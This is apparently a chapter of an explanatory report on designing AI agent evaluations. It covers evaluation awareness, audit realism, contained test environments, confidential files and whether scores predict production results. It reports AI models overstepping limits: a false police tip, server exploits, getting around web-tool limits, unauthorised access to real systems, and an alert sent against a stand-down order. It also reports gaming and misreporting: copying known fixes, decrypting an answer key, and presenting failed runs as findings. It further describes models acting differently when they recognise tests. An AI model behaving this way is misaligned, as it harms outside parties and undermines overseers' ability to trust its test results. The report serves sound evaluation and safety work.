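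Test awareness distorts propensity tests more than capability tests, because it can change the choice that a propensity test measures. A model that knows it is being tested still can't explain a clause it doesn't understand, and it usually has no reason to give a worse answer than it could. But its decision to send an unauthorised message may depend on whether it thinks the seller exists. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences. Awareness can also distort capability tests, since a model may deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

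### Spoken suspicion as a lower bound

The simplest measure is spoken suspicion, the share of trials in which the model writes in its reasoning or reply that it may be in a test. This is roughly a lower bound on awareness, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, shows that a model can recognise a test and behave differently without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The researchers trained coding models to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They then regenerated parts of one model's reasoning until it no longer mentioned tests. It still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a second model treated the same way kept a gap of 65 points. Because the researchers had trained this behaviour into the models,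 the experiment does not show how common such silent awareness is.

Evidence from ordinary models is harder to interpret. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in each of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. At least 93.9% of each model's answers did not mention a suspicion of being tested, and the signal barely predicted which answers did. However, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that such signals respond overwhelmingly to the standard layout of benchmark questions, so they may not represent a belief that the model is being tested.

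Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found written suspicion of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This fall is ambiguous because the newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have written about them less.

### Realism win rate as an upper bound

The other measure comes from asking a model directly. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) give a judge model a test transcript and a real one and ask which is the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart, while 10% means it picks out the test nine times in ten.

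A model that can't identify the test in a side-by-side comparison is unlikely to notice it unprompted in the middle of a task, so its accuracy in the comparison is a rough upper bound on its awareness during the task. A low win rate shows that the model could recognise the test, but not that it did so while working on the task.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out that this bound assumes the judge answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The result also depends on which real transcripts are used for comparison. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, their judge ranked harmful conversations as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A perfect simulation of a dangerous situation could therefore score well below 50% against ordinary sessions.

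The results also depend on which model wrote the real transcripts. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models classify one another's real sessions, and all six judged those from Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, enough to change which judge appeared most aware. The researchers recommend taking real transcripts from the same family of models as the judge.

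With those cautions, newer models seem better at recognising tests, so a test that passed for real use last year may not do so now. The same study measured the chance that a judge rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. This ranged from 0.76 for the weakest of 12 models to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

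*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that their results were barely correlated. Testers should therefore state which measure they used, and preferably report more than one.

### Refining each simulated action

Many propensity tests are audits, in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. The auditor works from a seed, a short instruction that describes the situation to create. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to make audits harder for the tested model to recognise.

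Their first method, critique refinement, spends more computing on each of the auditor's actions:

1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft and explains how to make it look more like real use. The auditor rewrites the draft, and the copy keeps whichever version looks more real. This happens twice for each draft.
3. The copy compares the four surviving versions in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the audit continues with the winner.

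The second method runs the tested model inside a real agent harness, such as Claude Code. The model then receives the same instructions, tool definitions and reminders as in production, while the auditor still controls the situation.

The researchers tried critique refinement on 149 seeds, and the real harness on 12 coding seeds and a rephrased version of each. The tested model itself judged each audit against real transcripts:

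| Tested model | Standard audit, 149 seeds | With critique refinement | Standard audit, coding seeds | With a real harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Even after refinement, Sonnet 4.6 could pick out the audit in about three out of four pairs, and Opus 4.8 in more than nine out of ten. The gains from using the production harness were larger than chance would explain only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Using the production harness also helps because a harness can change how well an agent performs.

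With a budget similar to critique refinement's, the researchers let the standard auditor try several versions of each audit and kept the most realistic. This gave a win rate of 18% for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds, so a larger budget alone doesn't explain the improvement from critique refinement.

Copies of the tested model chose the actions and judged the results, so some of the gain may come from tuning the audits to that judge. But two other models scored spoken suspicion, and it also fell with critique refinement, although GPT-5.5 had shown very little to begin with. The real harness did not reduce spoken suspicion.

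### What the added realism cost

The most realistic next step in an audit is often uneventful, so refinement can move an audit away from its purpose. For GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the audit followed its seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. The cause was GPT-5.5's feedback, which mentioned the audit's specific goal 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's. The score fell less for the other models, and the win rates still rose on seeds that the audit followed closely.

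Refinement also changed how the tested models behaved. The overall score for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. In one seed, the tested model monitors emissions at a power station. In the standard audit, GPT-5.5 found evidence of false reports and alerted the regulator twice, the second time against an order to stand down. In the refined audit, no emissions limit had been broken and the plant manager was reachable, so GPT-5.5 raised a single alert through the authorised channel and left the rest to management.

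Sonnet 4.6 changed in the other direction. It played a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. In the standard audit, where the instructions described the business openly, it refused nine times. With the refined instructions, which read like those of an ordinary online shop, it gave the customer a ranked list of sellers and stopped itself a turn later.

Comparing scores before and after refinement doesn't isolate the effect of awareness. The refined audits were harder to recognise as tests, but they were also longer and less blunt, and they put less pressure on the model.

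### The task and its surroundings

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish a model's awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment from awareness that comes from the task itself. Summarising a lease is an ordinary request however crude the simulation, but an email in which a firm's partner confesses to fraud looks like a test even in a perfect copy of the firm's mail system.

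To isolate the effect of the environment, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, had the auditor re-create the rest, and compared each result with the original. Critique refinement raised the win rate for all four models tested, and the real harness raised it for three. Using both did not reliably beat the better of the two, although the combination had worked best for every model on the earlier coding seeds, most of which involved high stakes. The researchers don't know why the results differed. With either method alone, the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the simulated surroundings were still recognisable even when the task was real.

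Kissane and colleagues found that making the environment more realistic does little for some scenarios. They gave an auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy from. When the auditor tested whether Sonnet 4.5 would cheat on programming tasks with an impossible test, this material raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the same material left the win rate near zero. Rewriting that scenario to be more plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the material then raised it only to 19.3%. A designer should therefore find out whether the task or the environment reveals the test before trying to improve either.

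### Tests that begin with real work

Another approach is to start from a real session and invent only the end. Lim and Neo took 100 public recordings of people working with coding agents and cut each off partway through. An auditor then continued the session for up to three exchanges, steering it towards a situation of interest. In one such situation, the agent's login fails and a nearby file contains a colleague's valid login.

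A judge compared 90 of these tests with a separate set of real sessions. The tests had a win rate of 0.42. The original recordings they came from had 0.43, which shows what real work scores with this judge. Audits that built the same situations from scratch had 0.29. The model voiced suspicion as rarely in the tests as in real sessions. It wondered whether it was in a test in five of 900 tests and never asserted that it was.

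The 90 tests came from only ten recordings, and the judge read the real opening along with the invented ending. The high win rate is therefore weak evidence of how convincing the ending would be by itself. But the tested model also reads the real opening, which may make the whole test more convincing to it too.

OpenAI does something similar with its own traffic, mainly to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removed identifying information, and had a model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones.

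Agents are harder to simulate because their tools' replies depend on files and services that have since changed. The researchers had another model simulate the tools for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. A judge shown the real and simulated endings of the same session mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies, and a read-only connection to network services. The 49.5% figure is much better than the win rates for audits in which a model invents everything, though the figures come from different judges and comparisons.

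Real material also has limits, because few outsiders have access to a developer's conversations and past sessions contain only situations that have already come up. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. Designers still have to invent scenarios for rare and dangerous situations, and invented scenarios are the easiest for models to recognise as tests.

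### Does awareness change behaviour?

Some experiments find large differences in behavior when a model suspects a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran an open model, Qwen3-32B, 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. It refused 34.7% of the time when it voiced no suspicion, 42.6% when it thought the user was testing its ability, and 79.8% when it thought the user was testing its safety. Requests that suggest a safety test may be more obviously harmful, which would explain part of the gap. Giving each request equal weight narrows the difference between the first and last figures from 45 percentage points to 35.

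To test whether suspicion affects compliance, the researchers took runs in which the model had shown no suspicion of being tested, replaced one sentence of its reasoning, and let it continue. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about a test of following complex instructions and one about a test of the ability to refuse. The paper is inconsistent about which sentence raised compliance, so this is better evidence that the kind of suspicion matters than of the direction of its effect.

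The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, though suppressing the signals may also have affected the model in other ways.

Other results suggest that suspecting a test has little effect on a model's behaviour. In the study by Kissane and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the more realistic audits as in the standard ones. Their judge could still identify most of the more realistic audits, though, so the model may have recognised both versions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing stated suspicion of a test had at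 most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% when they seemed to be under observation.

These findings can all be true. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that test awareness can make a model try to pass the test, or make it more willing to comply with a harmful request because no real harm seems likely. As with agent harnesses, opposite effects can cancel out in an average, so testers can't correct a score by subtracting a standard amount for awareness.

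Apollo Research gave evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to a system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

### What the law firm can do

For its questions about contracts, the firm mainly needs to replace real names with plausible fake ones rather than placeholders. It should take more care when testing whether the agent respects limits, such as whether it would use a colleague's login to open a restricted folder. The firm could start from a recording of a lawyer working with the agent on an old deal, cut it at a natural break, and simulate only the next few steps. The tested model can then compare the results with other recordings from the firm. Comparing real recordings with one another would give a baseline win rate.

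The firm can measure the effect of awareness directly by running the test with and without an obvious cue, such as a folder named "evaluation". If the agent misuses the login less often with the cue, its good behaviour partly depends on thinking it is being tested, and even the result without the cue may be too favourable. Detecting a difference takes many trials when misuse is rare. If the agent misuses the login in 3% of trials with the cue and 6% without it, the firm would need about 750 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

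## Reasons to keep a test environment different from production

Designers deliberately make some parts of a test different from production because an exact copy could harm outsiders, give different results each time, or expose confidential files. For example, a test of whether an agent would use a colleague's login should not give it a login that opens real files. Each deliberate difference can distort the score, so the designer has to find the version that distorts it least.

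### Harm to people outside the test

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. Claude had exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that was restricted or required a fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact".

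In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip suggesting it might have information. The tip reached only the site's spam records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic didn't discover the tip until September 28, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

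Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked all of the described cases in testing. That is weak evidence that the tools would block cases nobody has seen yet, so turning off access temporarily is reasonable.

In most of the actions, Claude couldn't complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. Tests can encourage this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that cybersecurity tests reward persistence and creativity, and that testers run them many thousands of times. The law firm's tests are milder, but four agents attempting 156 tasks five times each would still produce 3,120 trials. If an agent does something harmful in one trial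 in 1,000, the chance of at least one harmful trial is about 96%.

More serious incidents had come to light that summer, including three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a third party's test environment had internet access by mistake. The models had been told they had no internet access, which Anthropic thinks may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. In one case, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website.

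The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately turned on internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5's cyber abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Open internet access was then standard in AISI's cyber tests, but no longer is.

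A model that correctly recognises a test may therefore wrongly conclude that nothing it can reach is real. Stronger evidence that the environment is real may not stop it from acting harmfully. When Anthropic edited a transcript from one of the incidents to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. The law firm should also check that no real business uses the plausible names it invents for its test companies. All the agent's messages should go to a mail server inside the test, whatever address the agent types.

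Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to take several precautions. The environment's only outside connection should be to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for another way in when a target is offline. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no access may be false. A monitor should end any run that goes out of scope. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope runs.

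These precautions needn't remove the behaviour the test is meant to measure. A copy of the police site with a working form would have shown that the model was willing to send a false tip, without the tip reaching anyone. A read-only connection is a weaker remedy because it might have stopped the tip, but not all of the cases in which Claude reached data it wasn't supposed to read.

Written limits and monitors in the test environment create a mismatch if production lacks them. The law firm can avoid this by using the same ones in production. It should also count blocked attempts as failures. Otherwise, an agent that tried to email the seller in every trial would look as safe as one that never tried.

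### Snapshots, resets and isolation

Live systems also change between runs. For example, a new filing in an online company register could change the correct answer. Anthropic mentions this as a particular problem for research agents because their reference material changes constantly.

A snapshot fixes the starting state, and a reset restores it after each trial. Isolation keeps trials from affecting one another, including trials that run at the same time. Giving each trial a fresh copy of the files may not be enough. If two agents share a message system, one may read the seller's answer to the other's question. Each trial therefore also needs its own copy of the message log, the search index and any stored search results.

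Poor isolation between trials can give an agent an unfair advantage, as it did when Claude read the history left by earlier trials. Leftover files or a memory shortage can also make several trials fail together. Anthropic warns that such trials aren't independent. Five failures caused by the same overloaded server provide about as much evidence as one, and that evidence is about the server rather than the agent.

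Resetting everything between matters would be a mistake for an agent that learns from its earlier work. The firm can instead treat a series of matters as one trial, let the agent keep its notes throughout, and restore the original state before the next series so that one agent doesn't inherit another's notes.

Snapshots are hardest to make when the agent uses the web. In APEX-Agents, where web search is off, an agent never has to decide whether to search, which website to trust, or whether a law has changed since its model was trained. These decisions can be difficult. When Anthropic developed web search for its chat product, it needed many rounds of changes to stop the model from searching unnecessarily without discouraging useful research. Its tests included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and others that didn't, such as who founded Apple.

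The firm could build a frozen archive of every web page that its lawyers and a few agents open during practice runs, then give later agents a search tool that covers only those pages. The later agents would still have to choose when to search and what to believe. But an agent with an unusual approach may ask for a page that nobody saved, so the archive would favour agents that work like the ones that helped to build it.

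If the test needs the live web and the firm can contain the risks, it can alternate runs of two agents over the same few days. Changes to the web will then affect both about equally, so the comparison is fair. To compare them with a third agent three months later, the firm would have to run the first two again.

### Access that reveals the answer

Giving a model the same tools it has in production can also spoil a measurement. Software benchmarks often use real bugs that developers fixed long ago, and a model with web access can find the fixes online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the coding-tool company Cursor measured this effect.

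Cursor first had a model read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro at its "Max" setting. Cursor showed the auditing model the problem and the agent's actions, but not whether the solution had passed. The model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving the known fix. In 57% of all transcripts, the agent found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's own history.

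Cursor then repeated the tests in a restricted environment. Before each trial, its software replaced the project's history with a single entry containing the current code, and restored the original only for scoring. It blocked the internet except for approved sites that supply software packages. The table includes results from SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark:

| Benchmark | Model | Standard access | Restricted access |
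|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On the multilingual tasks, Composer 2.5 scored about 3 points higher than Opus 4.6 with standard access, but more than 4 points lower with restricted access. A buyer whose bugs have no published fix could have chosen the wrong model by relying on the standard scores.

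An agent that looks up an answer might also have been able to work it out. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro were retrieved fixes, it succeeded that way on about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions, so it probably solved around three-quarters of those tasks without the fix. An ability to solve tasks without looking up the fix may also explain why Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro, although it had exploited the project history in another tester's runs.

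The restrictions also blocked online documentation and ordinary uses of project history, so some of the drop may have come from losing legitimate help. The tiny drop for Opus 4.6 suggests that this help mattered little, at least for that model. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. Jain reports that the model tried to find the answer more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject because it has its own benchmark of non-public code, but its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

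The standard environment differs from production, even though developers also use the internet and project history at work. It combines an old problem with today's web, which may already contain the fix, whereas a developer with a new bug can't look up a fix that hasn't been written yet.

Removing only the information from after the task's date is therefore better than removing everything, because the agent can still read the earlier history, which may explain why the code is the way it is. SWE-bench's maintainers have since deleted later project history from their environments, but Cursor's tests used copies from before that change. Other details can also reveal the date. In one multilingual task from 2019, the installed copy of the program was newer than the bug. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug, inferred that someone had already fixed it, and went looking for the fix.

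The law firm faces the same problem when it tests agents on a past acquisition. The firm's system may contain the final memo, and the web may contain news of a lawsuit over a liability the agent is supposed to find. The firm should restore the data room, its internal files and the agent's legal sources to their state on a single date during the original review.

Some tests should leave access open. Jain's example is a test of how well an agent uses the surrounding context of a real codebase. But even a test of web research has to protect its answers. On BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure information online, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and decrypted its answer key in two of 1,266 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*.

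### Confidential files

Lawyers must keep their clients' information confidential, generally even after a matter ends. Many files also contain privileged communications, which a client can usually refuse to produce in court, and sharing them with outsiders can put that protection at risk. In an acquisition, most of the documents come from the seller, often under an agreement that lets the buyer's lawyers use them only for the deal. The client's permission to share them may therefore not be enough, particularly if the deal fell through and the seller still owns the company.

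Running a test can disclose the files, because an agent that uses a hosted model sends everything it reads to the model's provider. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Some evaluators withheld their private test prompts for this reason, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A law firm could lose more from disclosure than these evaluators could, so it should settle who may store or read the material before the first trial.

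The firm has three main ways to build its tests:

| Method | Fidelity | Legal risk | Can outsiders check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted real files | High, if the redaction preserves scans and links between documents | Moderate, because remaining details may identify the client | Usually only under a confidentiality agreement |
| Synthetic files | Limited by what the designer thinks to include | Low, if no client text went into them | Yes, if the designer publishes them |
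| Original files inside the customer's own systems | Highest | Lower, because the files stay there, but a hosted model still receives text | Only if the customer admits an assessor |

Even with names removed, a price, an industry and a closing date may be enough to identify a deal, especially for an agent with web access. Redaction can also damage the test. If "Northgate Ltd" and "Northgate Holdings" both become "Company A", the agent can no longer tell which subsidiary signed a contract. If the firm changes a loan amount in the contract but not in the accounts, it creates a discrepancy that a good agent will report. Redaction software may also turn a poor scan into clean text, which is easier to read. The firm should use a consistent replacement for each name, adjust related figures together, and edit the page images where it can.

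Synthetic files avoid most of this risk if the designer writes them from invented facts, as Harvey did for its fictional law firm. Having a model rewrite real contracts is less safe because the new versions may keep distinctive clauses or figures. The main advantage of synthetic files is that anyone can inspect them and repeat the test. An outsider can confirm that an agent missed a clause in a published synthetic lease, but not that the lease resembles real ones.

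Testing inside the customer's systems has the opposite trade-off. A vendor can send its agent to the law firm, which runs it on unredacted files and returns only the scores and a description of the failures. The firm's lawyers still need to review that description, because describing an unusual failure can reveal what was in the file. The vendor has to trust the firm's grading, and other buyers have to trust both the vendor and the firm. An independent assessor bound by the firm's confidentiality rules can check the grading without making the files public. The highest level of the reliability profiles for financial services uses this kind of arrangement.

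Public tests on synthetic files and private tests on real ones work best together. Suppose an agent scores 70% on a public synthetic set and 55% on the same kinds of questions about a firm's real files. Outsiders can verify the 70%, and the firm can publish the 15-point gap without releasing any documents. If several firms report similar gaps, buyers can start to use the synthetic score as a rough guide to performance on real files.

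### Which differences to accept

A test environment should differ from production only where matching it would cause harm, make runs impossible to compare, reveal the answer or expose confidential information. Even then, the designer should make the smallest change that solves the problem. For example, the designer should try diverting outgoing email before removing the email tool, and try deleting only the later project history before deleting all of it.

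The designer should then estimate how much the change affects the score. The law firm can compare redacted and original files inside its own network, where both are safe to use. To its list of differences and expected distortions, the firm should add the reason for each difference and a way to check the estimate:

| Difference from production | Reason | Likely effect on the score | How the firm checks |
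|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen archive instead of the live web | Harm, repeatability and published answers | Too low for agents that need unsaved pages | Count requests for missing pages |
| Emails go to a simulated seller | Harm | Too high if the simulated seller is more helpful than a real one | Have lawyers play the seller in a dozen tasks |
| Every trial starts from a snapshot | Repeatability | Too high if documents never change during a review | Add scripted changes to some trials |
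| Names and figures replaced | Secrecy | Too high if redaction makes the text cleaner | Run the same questions on the originals inside the firm |

Some effects are impossible to estimate safely. A test with no internet access can't show how an agent would behave with unrestricted access to real websites, even if the agent scores highly on contract review. The firm can instead change production to match the test, by giving the working agent the same archive and sending its emails to a lawyer for approval. It can add live access one service at a time, once it has a safe way to test each one.

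## Whether test scores predict results in production

Even a carefully designed test can give misleading scores, because nobody can foresee every important difference between the test and production. The most direct check is to compare the scores with results in production. Predictive validity is how well the scores forecast those results.

### Comparing scores with results

To measure predictive validity, an evaluator scores several versions of an agent in the test, measures the same versions in production, and compares the two sets of results. Suppose the law firm does this with four versions of its agent, using the share of standard questions that each answers correctly:

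| Version | Test | Production | Overstatement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 69% | 13 |
| B | 77% | 65% | 12 |
| C | 71% | 57% | 14 |
| D | 64% | 51% | 13 |

The test overstates every version's accuracy but ranks the versions correctly. The firm can use it to choose version A, or to reject a new prompt that lowers the score. It can't use the raw scores to decide whether an agent is good enough. If the firm requires 70% correct answers, A, B and C all meet that requirement on the test but fall short in production.

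Because the error is nearly constant, the firm could subtract 13 points from later test scores to predict production results. If a new version scored 86% in the test, the forecast would be 73%. The correction might fail if the new version used a different model, which could benefit more from the test's simplifications than the old one did.

Levels and rankings need separate measures. For levels, the evaluator can report the average error and how much the error varies between versions. A common measure for rankings is Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of versions the test orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one.

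Many studies report only Pearson's correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. In the example, the coefficient is 0.995 out of a possible 1, although every score is at least 12 points too high. A high correlation therefore doesn't mean that the scores are accurate.

Production results are harder to measure. If version A worked on deals in January and version B in June, the June deals may have been harder. A company with many users can avoid this with an A/B test, assigning users at random to one of two versions during the same period. The law firm has too few deals for that, but it could have all four versions, unable to send messages, review each new deal alongside its lawyers. A lawyer could then grade what each version finds.

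Reviewing deals in parallel also solves a selection problem. Companies normally release only the versions that test well, so they never learn whether a rejected version would have done well in use. The firm can include its weaker versions in the parallel reviews without risk to clients, as long as nobody relies on their output.

### What companies do before release

Many companies have no test scores to compare with production results. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026, first published in December 2025) is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents. Its main results cover the 86 survey responses about agents that were in production or in a pilot.

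Of the 20 teams, 15 had no benchmark set (a collection of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the other five, one built its set from scratch with answers from experts, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets. In the survey, only 39% compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human workers, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

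Among the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. Some of these teams sent the answers with low confidence scores to experts, along with a random sample of the rest.

The teams had practical reasons for working this way. Regulated fields had little public data, and collecting and labelling their own could take months. A vendor whose customers each had different tools couldn't use one test for all of them. Feedback from production could also be slow. An insurance agent's mistakes, for example, might show up only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. At the law firm, likewise, a missed clause may not cause trouble until years after the deal.

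These figures describe 2025, and the respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against reading them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. But *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from a separate survey of 27 AI product companies. In that survey, 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating it.

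### Tests built from companies' requirements

Lu and colleagues tried to make a benchmark more predictive by basing it on work that companies already wanted agents to do. Seven companies supplied the 94 tasks, which cover six fields, including finance, procurement and healthcare.

The researchers spent about a month with each company to find out what its tasks involved. One company initially asked for software to convert Word documents into a structured data format. In later meetings, the researchers learned that the agent would also have to identify the phases of a clinical trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to form fields, and check the constraints. The company and the researchers then chose a self-contained part of the work, and the company's experts supplied or checked the reference answers. Each company's tasks went through three or four rounds of testing with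 leading agents and revision.

The researchers deliberately left the instructions as incomplete as they had been at the company. In one task, the agent receives 24 résumés for an internship and must choose six candidates. Some criteria are objective, such as an earlier internship of more than three months, while others are vague, such as a passion for new technology. The grader compares the choices with the company's actual interview decisions.

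The best of 14 combinations of model and agent harness, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex harness. Scores also varied by field, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. If the company in the résumé task interviewed six people, an agent choosing at random would score about 25. Agents may therefore have been poor at choosing candidates, or the company's decisions may have depended on things that weren't in the résumés.

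Lu and colleagues interpret the low scores as evidence of a substantial gap between research and production. Early-2026 agents did fail much of this work under the companies' own criteria. But the study doesn't show how well the scores predict production results, because it doesn't compare them with the same agents' results for paying customers. An agent that scores 64 might do better in production because a user can answer its questions, or worse because the software is more complicated than the test's.

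### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI has tested leading models on tasks that its own employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and it grades the models by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the criteria in the October 2026 round. Their scores were also close on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra.

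Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that in the November round, none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index. Leading a benchmark index therefore doesn't show that a model can do an organisation's work to its usual standard.

An index can also hide differences in models' strengths, so two models with equal totals may perform differently on any particular job. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

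Epoch's tasks are closer to production than most benchmarks, but they come from one research organisation, and models may do better or worse at other organisations. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) covers more types of professional work, with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. The researchers ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering. The law firm therefore can't assume that the overall ranking applies to due diligence.

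Hong and colleagues explain that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model can do 65% of the job, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the outputs if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

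Scores on different tests of paid work can't be compared directly. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three such tests in February. The best scores were 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on OpenAI's GDPval. Brand and Burnham expect progress on all three to accompany greater usefulness, which is a reasonable judgement but not a measured relationship.

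### Nubank's simulated customers

Few companies publish test and production results for the same versions of an agent, but Nubank, a digital bank with 135 million customers in Latin America, has done so. It tests its customer-service agents with Snowglobe, a commercial product that uses language models to simulate the customers and the replies from the bank's tools. In the talk *Simulation-Maxxing* (2026), Rajpal and Gupta claim that these simulations help predict how a new version will perform in production.

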